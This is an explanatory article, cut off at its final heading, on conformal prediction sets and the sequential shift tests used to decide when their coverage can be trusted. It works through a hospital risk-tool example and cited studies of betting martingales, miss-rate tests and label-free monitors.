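# Trusting a conformal calibration only while a shift test stays silent

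## Calibrated prediction sets and the test that watches them

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a predictive model to produce a set of answers for each case, rather than a single answer. The set is guaranteed to contain the true answer at a rate the user picks in advance, such as 90%. This guarantee needs no assumption about the model, though a poor model produces larger sets. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described an early form in 1998, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) is a textbook account of the theory developed since.

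Conformal calibration requires the cases seen in use to resemble the calibration cases. They can stop doing so when a hospital replaces a scanner, or when a new infection arrives that is unusually severe in children. A common safeguard is to run a sequential test alongside the model. This is a statistical test that updates after every outcome and can raise an alarm at any time. The operator trusts the calibration until the test raises an alarm.

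The example used throughout is a hospital with a risk tool that gives each newly admitted patient a probability for each of three outcomes: recovery on the ward, deterioration on the ward, and transfer to intensive care. The hospital has 999 past cases with known outcomes and accepts a miss rate of 10%, where a miss is a patient whose true outcome lies outside the prediction set. Each day clinicians determine and record the outcomes of 100 new patients.

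### From scores to a threshold

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method, trains the model on one set of data and calibrates it on another. Let n be the number of calibration cases and α the target miss rate. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Train the model on other data and freeze it.
2. Choose a score, a number that is larger the worse an answer fits the model's prediction. For the risk tool, take one minus the probability that the model gave to the answer.
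3. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration cases.
4. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new case, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With n = 999 and α = 0.10, k is 900. Suppose the 900th smallest score is 0.85. The prediction set then contains every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. For a patient with probabilities 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08, the set contains the first two outcomes, recovery and deterioration on the ward.

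The guarantee requires exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the data does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy it, and so does a finite dataset after a random shuffle. If the 999 calibration cases and the new one are exchangeable, and no two scores tie, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the true answer when the new score is among the lowest 900, which happens with probability 900/1,000. In general the probability is k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α. The "+1" counts the new case and matters for small samples. With only eight calibration cases, the formula gives k = 9, but there is no ninth score, so the method has to return every answer.

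Statisticians call this marginal coverage because it averages over everything random in the set-up. It averages over patients, so coverage can be higher on one ward than another. It also averages over the draw of the calibration set, which is more awkward for anyone running the tool.

### The luck of one calibration set

The hospital draws its calibration set once and keeps the resulting threshold. If the 999 cases happen to be easy, the threshold will be too low and the tool will keep missing more than 10% of future patients, even without a shift.

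When the cases are independent and identically distributed, the variation in the threshold's long-run coverage can be calculated exactly. The distribution function of the scores turns them into uniform random numbers without changing their order. The coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers, which follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. The miss rate is one minus the coverage, so it follows a Beta(n+1−k, k) distribution.

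For the hospital, the true miss rate follows a Beta(100, 900) distribution. Its mean is the promised 0.10, and its variance is α(1−α)/(n+2), which gives a standard deviation of about 0.0095. The 99% upper bound is about 0.12. So nearly half of all hospitals that follow the procedure correctly will have a true miss rate above 10%, and about one in a hundred will have one above 12%. Nobody would quickly notice the difference between ten and twelve misses a day, because chance alone moves the daily count by about three in either direction.

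*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) notes that when practitioners have only one calibration set, marginal guarantees can fail systematically for those whose set is unlucky. A hospital that wants 99% confidence in a miss rate of at most 10% can raise its threshold from the 900th smallest score to roughly the 922nd, which makes its prediction sets larger. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that exchangeability alone does not support the Beta law. Their derivation needs independent, identically distributed data, a stronger condition than the marginal guarantee requires.

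### Betting against exchangeability

The monitoring test uses the same ranking. When clinicians settle a new patient's outcome, the hospital computes the score of the true answer and ranks it among reference scores, to begin with the 999 from calibration. The conformal p-value is

p = (number of reference scores below the new one + U) / (number of reference scores + 1),

where U is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 that smooths the rank (it also breaks ties, if there are any). If 830 of the 999 scores lie below the new one and U is 0.4, then p = 830.4/1,000, or about 0.83. Under exchangeability p is uniform on [0,1]. A high p-value marks an answer that fitted the prediction badly, and against the original 999 scores a miss is exactly a p-value of 0.9 or more. (Some authors rank from the other end. In the textbook, and in the work of Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, which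 uses monitoring of sepsis risk as an example, small p-values are the worrying ones.)

One odd p-value proves little. To accumulate evidence, imagine a bettor who starts with a capital of 1 and stakes it, case by case, against the claim that the p-values are uniform. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use a very simple bet, which multiplies the capital by

1 + ε(p − 0.5).

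The bettor must choose ε before seeing p. The bettor gains on high p-values if ε is positive and on low p-values if it is negative, and does not bet if ε = 0. When p is uniform, the factor averages exactly 1 for any ε, so the game is fair as long as exchangeability holds. The running capital is called the wealth process, and when the bets are placed this way on conformal p-values, it is a conformal test martingale ("martingale" is the mathematical name for a fair game).

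Here are four patients, with ε = 1 throughout. The last column instead follows the Simple Jumper, the strategy Vovk and colleagues use in their experiments. It starts by dividing the capital equally among three accounts with ε = −1, 0 and 1. Before each case, it pools 1% of every account and redistributes the pool equally among them.

| Patient | p | Factor at ε = 1 | Wealth at ε = 1 | Wealth of the Simple Jumper |
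|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.22 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 1.77 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.21 | 2.15 | 1.15 |

The third patient's prediction set misses the true outcome. The Jumper gains more slowly because it bets on both directions of drift, and on the first case its two opposed accounts cancel exactly. Betting in both directions also lets it detect a drift towards low scores.

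A typical bettor loses wealth even in a fair game. With ε = 1 and uniform p-values, wealth typically shrinks by about 4% per case and stands near 0.01 after an uneventful day of 100 patients. The average stays at 1 only because wealth grows very large on a few rare paths. The Jumper's idle account slows the loss. Under a gross shift, by contrast, wealth climbed to around 10⁷⁰ when Vovk and colleagues calibrated on white wines and then fed in red ones.

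### What the false-alarm bound covers

The hospital raises the alarm the first time the wealth reaches 1/δ. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, states that under exchangeability

P(the wealth ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ.

Suppose the bettor stops on first reaching a wealth of 1/δ. In a fair game, their expected final wealth is at most the 1 they started with. Reaching 1/δ contributes at least 1/δ times its probability to that expectation, so its probability is at most δ. The hospital sets δ = 0.01, which puts the alarm at a wealth of 100. With ε = 1, no single case can multiply the wealth by more than 1.5, so even the worst run of patients needs twelve outcomes to trigger the alarm.

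If nothing shifts, the chance of a false alarm over the tool's whole life is at most 1%, however often someone checks. Many older change detectors instead control the average run length, the expected number of cases before a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that the two criteria exclude each other. A detector with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, and it may well do so early if it runs long enough on other occasions to keep the average up.

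The 1% bound is also conservative. Under exchangeability the p-values are uniform whatever the data look like, so anyone can simulate the wealth from random numbers and count how often it reaches 100. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) develops this kind of calibration to improve alarm thresholds. But in a conformal example in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), a threshold below 1/δ, tuned for 200 observations, met its false-alarm target at 200, and the false-alarm rate exceeded the target when monitoring continued. A hospital with no planned end date for monitoring is therefore better off using 1/δ.

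To keep the game fair, each bet can use past p-values and nothing else from the data. In *Conformal e-testing*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2020) show that if the bets may also depend on the collection of actual observations, the wealth can grow large even without a shift. For any threshold, they construct exchangeable data on which the wealth crosses it with probability arbitrarily close to 1. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that any martingale that stays fair for a bettor who sees the full data is constant, and so useless as a test.

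The same restriction affects how staff can interpret the wealth on an ordinary day. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) warns that conformal test martingales lose their validity as evidence at stopping times that depend on the full data. The 1% bound still holds because it covers every moment at once. But a manager who checks the wealth because the raw records look odd, and finds it at 30, cannot treat the 30 as the result of a fair bet.

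### Growing and fixed references

After the first new patient there is a choice to make. The hospital can add each new score to the reference, so that the second patient is up against 1,000 scores and the third against 1,001. Or it can rank every patient against the original 999. (This concerns only the test. The threshold for the prediction sets stays where calibration put it.)

When the reference grows to include each new score, the p-values are independent as well as uniform, because the rank of the newest score among all scores so far carries no information about the order in which the earlier ones arrived. The game above is therefore fair without modification. However, cases from after a shift also enter the reference and make later ones look ordinary, which reduces the test's power.

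A fixed reference avoids that contamination but makes the p-values dependent, because they are all computed from the same 999 cases. If those cases happen to have slightly low scores, new patients will always tend to rank slightly high, and a bettor that learns from past p-values will profit from this bias even when nothing has shifted. By a rough calculation, a calibration set one standard deviation from typical moves the average p-value by about 0.009. The best constant bet on that bias would bring the wealth to 100 after some 9,200 outcomes, or three months at the hospital's pace. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe this as the reason that naive betting against a fixed reference inflates false alarms.

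There are two repairs. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty from each bet, proportional to the bet's size and large enough to cover the plausible error in the reference. With 999 scores and 99% confidence in the standard error band, a bet gains only when the p-value differs from 0.5, in the right direction, by more than about 0.05. The band itself still has a 1% chance of being wrong. Liu and colleagues give the formula that combines the risks, and for the hospital the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most about 2%.

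The other repair corrects the odds. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, work out exactly how each rank depends on those before it. The 999 reference scores leave 1,000 gaps for a new score to fall into, counting the two ends. The first patient's score falls into each gap with probability 1/1,000. The second patient's score falls into that same gap with probability 2/1,001, and into each other gap with probability 1/1,001. Each further hit makes its gap more likely to be hit again. This is a Pólya urn, where one returns every ball drawn along with another of the same colour, and *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) gives the same law for p-values that share a calibration set. At these odds the bet is fair again, and the 1% bound holds without a tax, but only on average over calibration draws, whereas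 the taxed bet protects almost every individual calibration set.

### The gate

Let Mₜ be the wealth after the outcome of case t, and let the alarm time τ be the first t at which Mₜ reaches 1/δ, or infinity if that never happens. The gate connects the test to the tool by having the hospital use the calibrated set for case t exactly when τ ≥ t, which means that M₁ through Mₜ₋₁ have all stayed below 100. "Silence" at case t means only that these values have stayed below 100.

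The decision to trust case t thus uses only outcomes before t. It could hardly do otherwise in practice, since the patient needs a prediction before anyone knows the outcome. But a later audit can easily get this wrong by counting a case as trusted only if the alarm was still silent after it. That drops the case that set off the alarm. Wealth at ε = 1 can rise only on a p-value above 0.5, so the dropped case is likelier than most to be a miss, and the coverage figure comes out too high. The patient in that case received a trusted prediction, so a miss there counts against coverage.

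The gate is slightly less responsive because clinicians adjudicate outcomes in daily batches of 100, and every prediction in a batch relies on the test's wealth at the end of the previous batch. If the 37th outcome of the day raises the wealth above 100, the other 63 patients already have their prediction sets.

Software for the test is easy to find. MAPIE's *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier* demonstrates two betting strategies in a standard Python library. The operator has to add the rule that the coverage figure is trusted only while the test raises no alarm. The package presented in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) deliberately leaves the response to an alarm as a separate design choice, and Vovk and colleagues proposed their test as a signal to retrain the model. Ville's inequality does not justify relying on the coverage figure just because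 there has been no alarm.

The bound δ limits how often the alarm sounds when the data have not changed, but by itself it implies nothing about coverage. For example, if a bettor always plays ε = 0, the wealth stays at 1 forever and the alarm never sounds. The false-alarm probability is zero, which satisfies the bound for every δ, but the gate also stays open through any shift, including one that makes every prediction a miss. The hospital needs to know how often the next patient's prediction set will miss when the alarm has not sounded.

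## Choosing what the test should watch

A bettor who bets on the wrong data can leave the gate open as long as one who never bets. The hospital can choose among the streams of inputs, scores of the true answers, and misses. The inputs are whatever the model receives at admission, such as age, blood pressure and test results, and they are available at once for every patient. The scores, which the conformal test martingale uses, and the misses become available only when clinicians settle the outcome. A miss is a score above the hospital's threshold of 0.85, so the miss stream is a coarser version of the score stream.

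### Three changes at one hospital

Suppose the hospital admits equal numbers of stable and frail patients. The model gives a stable patient probabilities of 0.70 for recovery on the ward, 0.22 for deterioration on the ward and 0.08 for intensive care. It gives a frail patient probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 for the same outcomes. At the threshold of 0.85, the set for a stable patient leaves out intensive care, and the set for a frail patient leaves out recovery. At calibration, 10% of stable patients went to intensive care and 10% of frail patients recovered on the ward, so the miss rate was 10% in both groups.

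The table shows three ways in which this hospital could change. Outcomes for frail patients stay the same throughout.

| Situation | Stable patients: recovery / deterioration / intensive care | Overall miss rate | Inputs change | Scores change | Miss rate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At calibration | 70% / 20% / 10% | 10% | | | |
| Slower recoveries | 50% / 40% / 10% | 10% | no | yes | no |
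| New infection | 50% / 20% / 30% | 20% | no | yes | yes |
| Healthier intake (80% of admissions are stable) | 70% / 20% / 10% | 10% | yes | yes | no |

Slower recoveries move a tenth of all patients from a score of 0.30 to 0.78, which is still below the threshold. The average p-value rises from 0.50 to about 0.57. A bettor with ε = 1 who ranks new patients against the original 999 scores would typically reach a wealth of 100 after about 180 outcomes (ignoring the corrections that a fixed reference needs). The alarm would correctly indicate that exchangeability had failed, but the sets' miss rate would still be 10%.

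The new infection doubles the miss rate, but the same kinds of patient still arrive in the same proportions, and the model gives them the same probabilities. Anything a test computes from the inputs or the model's outputs therefore has the same distribution as before the infection, so the test is no more likely to raise an alarm, however many patients it processes. Under the healthier intake, by contrast, an input test can raise an alarm even though coverage is unharmed.

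In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind for coverage of each answer separately. They construct two deployments with identical past data and identical new inputs. In one but not the other, a certain answer also occurs among inputs where it scores badly. Even with unlimited inputs, a method without new labels has to treat the two deployments alike, so if it covers that answer in both, it must return needlessly large sets in one.

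Their proof allows any shift, but narrower assumptions can restore a guarantee without labels. The usual one is covariate shift, where the inputs may change but the probability of each answer given the input stays the same. If the hospital could rely on that assumption, an input test that detected no shift would be some evidence that coverage still holds. But the inputs contain no evidence for the assumption, and a new infection is the sort of event that breaks it. Labels do solve the problem, but by Han and colleagues' formula, the hospital would need at least 61 settled cases of each of its three outcomes to set separate, finite thresholds with 99% confidence.

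### Betting on misses

A test can also bet directly on misses. Let M be 1 for a miss and 0 for a covered case, and let b be the allowance, the highest miss rate that the hospital will tolerate. Before monitoring starts, the hospital fixes a number λ between 0 and 1/b. After each outcome it multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(M − b).

If the next case has probability m of being a miss, given all earlier cases, this factor averages 1 + λ(m − b). As long as the miss rate stays within the allowance (m ≤ b), the average is at most 1, so the game is fair or unfavourable to the bettor. Ville's inequality also covers unfavourable games, so an alarm at 1/δ still has a false-alarm probability of at most δ. Requiring λ ≥ 0 ensures that the bettor profits only from an excess of misses, and requiring λ ≤ 1/b prevents the wealth from going negative. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded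 data* (2026) gives the same range for a one-sided test of a mean. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) shows that every test martingale for the hypothesis that bounded data have mean b takes this form, if λ may vary with past data.

The choice of λ becomes easier to understand if the hospital names a miss rate q that it would want to detect, and sets

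λ = (q − b) / (b(1 − b)).

The two possible factors are then

- for a miss, 1 + λ(1 − b) = 1 + (q − b)/b = q/b;
- for a covered case, 1 − λb = 1 − (q − b)/(1 − b) = (1 − q)/(1 − b).

Each is a likelihood ratio, the probability of what happened if the miss rate is q divided by its probability if the miss rate is b. As q rises from b to 1, λ rises from 0 to 1/b. At q = 1 the bettor stakes everything on a miss, so a single covered patient reduces the wealth to zero.

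The allowance b should be higher than the 10% target. With b = 0.10, the false-alarm bound would not apply to the many correctly calibrated hospitals whose calibration set was slightly unlucky. With b = 0.12, it applies to all but about 2% of correctly calibrated hospitals. Adding this 2% risk to the 1% risk from the betting gives a total false-alarm risk of about 3%.

With b = 0.12 and q = 0.20, λ is about 0.76. A miss multiplies the wealth by 1.67 and a covered case multiplies it by 0.91. A day with 20 misses among 100 patients therefore multiplies the wealth by about 13, and two such days are enough to raise an alarm. An ordinary day with 10 misses multiplies it by about 0.03.

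The wealth from this bet tends to grow only if the true miss rate is above about 15.7%, so the test will usually stay silent at a miss rate of 14%, even though that exceeds the allowance. The hospital can make the test detect smaller excesses by dividing the starting capital among several values of q, some of them close to b.

A long period with a low miss rate causes a more serious problem. *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies* (2026) includes a short proof that, with a fixed positive bet, wealth tends to zero when the true mean is below the tested value. After ten ordinary days at a 10% miss rate, the hospital's wealth is about 10⁻¹⁵. If the new infection arrives then, the test typically takes about fifteen days to raise an alarm, instead of two.

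One remedy is to hold back capital for bettors who start later. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses such a scheme in a different monitor, setting aside a share 1/(s(s+1)) of the capital for a bettor who starts at case s. The shares add up to 1, so the false-alarm bound still holds. If the scheme is applied to misses, the bettor who starts on the eleventh day gets only about a millionth of the capital but has no losses to recover. The alarm would typically come after seven days, which is still slow. This delay is a consequence of requiring a false-alarm bound that holds for the tool's whole life.

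### Whether a harmless shift deserves an alarm

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that a monitor should ignore shifts that do not hurt performance. Data change all the time in practice, and each unnecessary alarm can delay a deployment or lead to expensive retraining. On this view, the hospital should not suspend its tool because patients recover more slowly or arrive healthier.

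This method works for any bounded loss, including misses. The operator first uses held-out labelled data to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's average loss under the original conditions. As outcomes arrive, the operator updates a lower confidence bound on the average loss so far, built to hold at all times simultaneously. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance. If the bounds fail with probabilities δ₁ and δ₂, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. The operator can also replace the estimated original loss with a fixed limit, much like the allowance in the miss test.

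In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas tracked coverage itself. They built prediction sets for an image classifier with a target miss rate of 10%, then added three levels of artificial fog to the images. They counted a five-point fall in coverage as significant. Only the densest fog consistently caused a harmful loss of coverage. At a target miss rate of 5%, which makes the sets larger, fog did less harm. An alarm from a test for any change in the images would have been correct at all three levels.

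When the data may keep drifting, the method tests the average loss since monitoring began. The hospital should be careful with this average because it can stay low after the miss rate rises. If the tool misses 10% of patients for ten weeks and 20% after that, the average does not pass 15% for another ten weeks. Until then, a monitor with a 15% limit correctly stays silent, even though one patient in five is getting a set that misses. The miss test above has a stricter hypothesis, which requires the miss rate to stay within the allowance at every case.

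There are also good reasons to test exchangeability. The promise of 90% coverage depends on it, and a miss test with an allowance of 12% does not check whether the miss rate is 10%. Scores also carry more information than misses. Under the new infection, the score bettor with ε = 1 typically turns a starting wealth of 1 into 100 after about 135 outcomes, while the miss test takes about 180. Testing misses takes longer when the allowance is smaller. A likelihood-ratio bet detects a doubling of the miss rate after about 100 outcomes when the allowance is 10%, but needs about 1,200 when it is 1%.

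A score test can raise an alarm before coverage falls. If a new scanner gradually makes the model less certain, the scores of true answers may climb through 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 before many of them cross 0.85. The miss stream shows no sign of this until scores start to cross 0.85.

Scores can also help diagnose what kind of shift occurred. Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, distinguishes label shift, where the frequency of each answer changes (flu becomes more common), from concept shift, where the cases with a given answer look different (a new flu strain has different symptoms). Vovk tests for concept shift by ranking each new case only among earlier cases with the same answer. On 9,298 handwritten digits, an ordinary exchangeability test reached a wealth above 10¹⁸. The test for concept shift reached about 10¹⁰, and the test for label shift ended even higher than the ordinary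 one. A change in the mix of digits was therefore enough to explain the ordinary test's alarm. Vovk proposes such tests mainly to help decide when to retrain, and regards concept shift as the more dangerous kind.

Podkopaev and Ramdas reply that it is hard to make a conformal test martingale tolerate harmless shifts, and in their simulations many such martingales also missed harmful ones. Prinster and colleagues weight the p-values so that the test tolerates some changes in the inputs. The choice of test depends largely on what the hospital does after an alarm. If an alarm withdraws the tool from every ward, the miss test is the better trigger, because it responds to the failure that would justify withdrawal. If an alarm only prompts a statistician to look at the data, the score test's earlier warning is worth some alarms over harmless shifts. The hospital can also run both tests and give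 each half of δ, which raises each alarm level from 100 to 200.

Farran's monitor tests something close to the scores, for models that predict a whole distribution over a number, such as length of stay. It needs the outcome of each case to compute the probability integral transform, which is the probability that the model gave to values at or below the true one. These numbers are uniform between 0 and 1 if the model is well calibrated, but the monitor tests only whether their distribution has changed. It ranks each number among all earlier ones and bets on a change. Its silence is therefore no assurance that calibration was good to begin with, because a model that was badly calibrated from the first patient, and stays equally bad, would not be expected to set off an alarm. After a change, the signal also fades if the alarm does not come soon enough, because the newer numbers join the earlier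 ones used for comparison.

### When outcomes are late or never arrive

Late outcomes don't necessarily invalidate a score test or a miss test, but they delay the alarm. If the hospital's outcomes took 30 days to settle, about 3,000 patients would receive prediction sets between a shift and the test's first relevant outcome. Outcomes whose waiting periods overlap can also add dependence between cases.

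Some systems never receive the true outcome for the cases in which they issue a prediction set. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies systems that, for each case, either issue a prediction set or request the true answer, never both. When a case is referred to a human, an operator can still work out which set the system would have issued and check it against the human's answer. But the miss rate among referred cases applies to the rest only if referrals are random, and systems usually refer their hardest cases.

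Monitors that use no new labels replace the missing outcomes with a proxy. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict the first model's errors from the inputs. It uses labelled data to choose a cut-off, flags cases with predicted errors above it as likely large errors, and tracks the share of flagged cases in deployment. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that wrongly flagged cases are, on average over time, no more common in deployment than in the original data.

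That assumption protects against false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor catches a harmful shift. Amoukou and colleagues tested the monitor on US census data, with income classifiers trained in one state and used in the others over five years. It detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. That is a respectable result without labels, but the monitor still missed more than half of the harmful shifts. It would miss the new infection completely, because the second model receives the same inputs as before and flags the same share of patients.

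Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, instead track a model's explanations. Their model classifies graphs, which are networks of connected points, and the explanation is a second program's estimate of how much the model relies on each connection. The idea is that a model may be able to recognise a graph from either of two patterns. If one decays, the model starts to rely on the other, so the explanation changes at once, while the predictions stay correct until the second pattern also decays.

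Szandala and Raczkowski simulated six kinds of change, with 30 runs of each and predictions registered in advance, and measured how many time steps the alarm came before conformal coverage collapsed. The median lead was 13 steps when points in the first pattern disappeared, 9 when its connections thinned out, and 8 when removal was mixed with irrelevant new connections. When the first pattern's connections were rerouted through new points, the alarm came 14 steps too late. With a second statistic, which they added after seeing this failure, it came 8.5 steps early. The alarm gave no useful lead when both patterns were lost suddenly, as they had predicted, and the main statistic raised no alarm for a harmless change.

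How far the alarm preceded the collapse depended on whether the model had a second pattern to fall back on. In the 18 of 30 models that had one, the alarm came 29 steps before the collapse under removal, but in the other 12 it typically came after. Checking for a fallback requires labels and knowledge of which pattern will decay.

The most relevant result for the gate comes from a control experiment in which Szandala and Raczkowski increased the density of background connections without changing what the model relied on. Coverage collapsed in all 30 runs. The main statistic raised no alarm in any of them, though the second statistic did in 29. When they injected drift into real Bitcoin transactions, the main statistic raised an alarm 27 steps before errors rose. None of their label-free signals gave warning before the real shutdown of a darknet market. An operator could use such a monitor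 as an extra source of alarms, but should not treat the absence of an alarm as support for a coverage figure.

Even a few true labels help a great deal. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model label most cases, then use a few true labels to estimate and subtract the resulting error. The loss estimate is unbiased however bad the labelling model is, though a better model leads to faster alarms. In an image experiment with one true label for every fifteen unlabelled images, the loss passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, a monitor using only the true labels raised one at about step 800, and a monitor with no true labels never raised one during the experiment. The permitted false-alarm rate was 25%, far higher than the hospital's.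 The true labels must come from the same population as the other cases, so a hospital that can confirm only ten outcomes a day should pick those ten patients at random.

The table below sets out the options. In every row, silence means only that the test has not gathered enough evidence against the claim.

| What the test watches | Outcomes needed during use | Claim that silence can support |
|---|---|---|
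| Inputs, or the model's outputs | None | The inputs have not changed. This bears on coverage only if the probability of each answer given the input is also unchanged. |
| Predicted errors or explanations | None, but labelled data beforehand | The proxy has not moved. This bears on coverage only if the proxy still tracks misses. |
| Probability integral transforms | Every case, or a random sample | Calibration has not changed since monitoring began, whether it was good or bad. |
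| Scores ranked against the calibration scores | Every case, or a random sample | New scores are exchangeable with the calibration scores, which would imply the promised average coverage. |
| Misses, with an allowance b | Every case, or a random sample | The miss rate has not exceeded b. |
| Average loss so far, with a few true labels and many model-made ones | A small random sample | The average miss rate since monitoring began has not exceeded the original rate plus the tolerance. |

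## Checking that the running system meets the test's assumptions

A test that bets on the right quantity can still give meaningless results, because the system around it affects the numbers it receives. Many deployed models keep learning from recent outcomes. Some forecast several days at once, so neighbouring forecasts share part of their outcomes. Both practices can set off alarms when nothing has changed, and continued learning can also keep the alarm silent after a large change.

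### Alarms without a shift

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, built a forecasting system that monitors itself and counted its alarms. A small adapter, which kept learning during use, corrected the forecasts of three frozen pretrained models based on recent errors. Each forecast covered the next 96 time steps of one of five public data series, on electricity use, road traffic, weather and transformer temperature. In the main design, a forecast's score was the sum of its 96 squared errors, each divided by the variance that the adapter expected. A conformal test martingale monitored these scores and raised an alarm when its wealth reached 20 (δ = 0.05), which changed how the adapter learned.

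Three versions of the gated adapter ran on every model and series, with three random seeds each. All 135 runs on uncorrupted data raised at least one alarm, typically within the first 500 steps. In these runs the adapter received each outcome immediately, which is impossible in practice, but the alarms persisted when outcomes arrived 96 steps late.

The gate compared each score with only the latest 250 and restarted its wealth after every alarm. Ville's inequality does not cover that design, so Han and colleagues also ran the standard test on saved scores, with a growing reference and no restarts. The test reached the alarm level in all 180 runs. Exchangeable scores would have produced at most nine such runs on average.

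Real series change, so a valid test could have raised some of these alarms. But the system also raised alarms in 60 of 60 simulated runs in which the relationship between forecasts and outcomes never changed. The gate alone raised an alarm in at most one run of 60 when fed independent random scores. The betting therefore worked, and the problem lay in the scores. The adapter was still learning how noisy the data were, and as its estimate improved, the average score rose from about 90 to 96. The test correctly detected this rise, but the system itself had caused it. Extending the warm-up before monitoring from 500 steps to 2,000 removed every alarm.

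On the real series, fixing the noise estimate did not help, and neither did reweighting the p-values for changes in the inputs, as Prinster and colleagues propose. With the stricter alarm threshold of a wealth of one million, the test still raised an alarm in all 90 runs that the team re-examined. Even the errors of the frozen models, with no adapter, set off the alarm in all 45 runs.

### Labels that overlap

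One cause is that the system makes a new 96-step forecast at every step. The first forecast covers steps 1 to 96 and the second covers steps 2 to 97, so their labels, the true values used to score them, share 95 of 96 entries.

Suppose the forecasts are as good as they can be, so that only independent noise remains. Let xₜ be the squared noise at step t, divided by its variance. The score of forecast i is then

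sᵢ = xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ + … + xᵢ₊₉₅.

The next score drops xᵢ, adds xᵢ₊₉₆ and keeps the other 95 terms, so the scores form a moving sum. Two scores k steps apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96, which is 0.99 for neighbours and 0.5 for scores 48 steps apart. From 96 steps onwards, the correlation is zero and the two scores are independent. Exchangeability would require the first and second scores to be related in the same way as the first and the 97th, so these scores are not exchangeable, even though each has the same distribution and nothing has shifted. A single burst of noise raises 96 scores in a row, and a bettor can profit from it repeatedly.

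Han and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulation. They gave the scorer the true forecasts and noise level, so it had nothing to learn. In one version every label had fresh noise, and in the other, overlapping labels reused the same noise, as they do in reality. With fresh noise, the standard test reached the alarm level in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, depending on the random numbers used for the p-values, which is consistent with the bound of three on average. With reused noise, it reached that level in 58 or 59 runs. When the adapter was also learning, reusing noise raised the count from 1 or 2 to 54 or 55.

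If the test uses only every 96th forecast, the labels share no entries. The scores in the simulation are then independent and identically distributed, so the false-alarm bound holds again. The proof covers only a scorer that already has the truth. A learning adapter carries information from each label into later forecasts, so its scores can be dependent even when the labels do not overlap. Alarms were also rare with a learning adapter, but no theorem guarantees this.

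Spacing also helped on the real series. The standard test raised an alarm on about 65% of short blocks of consecutive scores from the adapted system, but on only about 4% of equally long sequences of scores taken 96 steps apart. Spacing helped less with the frozen models' errors, which set off the alarm in 26 of 45 clean runs even with a full horizon between forecasts. Real errors can follow patterns longer than one forecast, such as the weekly cycle in electricity use.

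The hospital's risk tool makes one prediction per admission, so its labels don't overlap. If the hospital also forecast each morning how many intensive-care beds it would need on each of the next seven days, consecutive labels for that forecast would share six days.

A loss test is less sensitive to learning. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas to models that update after deployment by scoring each version of the model on the cases it handled. The hypothesis still concerns only the average loss, so learning alone does not cause false alarms. However, the method assumes independent data, which rules out overlapping labels.

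### Learning that removes the evidence

Han and colleagues also tested whether their system would detect a real change. From partway through each series onward, they added a constant offset to every label. In the first 96 steps after the smaller of two offsets was added, the adapted system's scores rose to between 1.6 and 5.5 times their earlier average. Over the next 96 steps, they fell to between 0.2 and 1.2 times that average. (These figures exclude the weather series, where the adapter was unstable.) The adapter had adjusted to the change within one forecast horizon, so a test that uses every 96th score would include at most one high score.

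The frozen models' scores, by contrast, stayed at 14 to 17 times their earlier average for at least 2,000 steps. A change detector that used every 96th score from these models raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs with the offset, and in none of the 45 without it. The same detector raised no alarms within 960 steps when it used the adapted system's scores.

Some of this silence is justified, because the adapter reduced the errors. Outside the weather series, its errors after the change were between 16% and 73% of the frozen models' errors, depending on the series and the model. If the test stays silent on the adapted scores, the corrected forecasts may have recovered, but the data may still be abnormal. The adapter would learn a faulty sensor's constant error as readily as a real change.

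### A threshold that follows the scores

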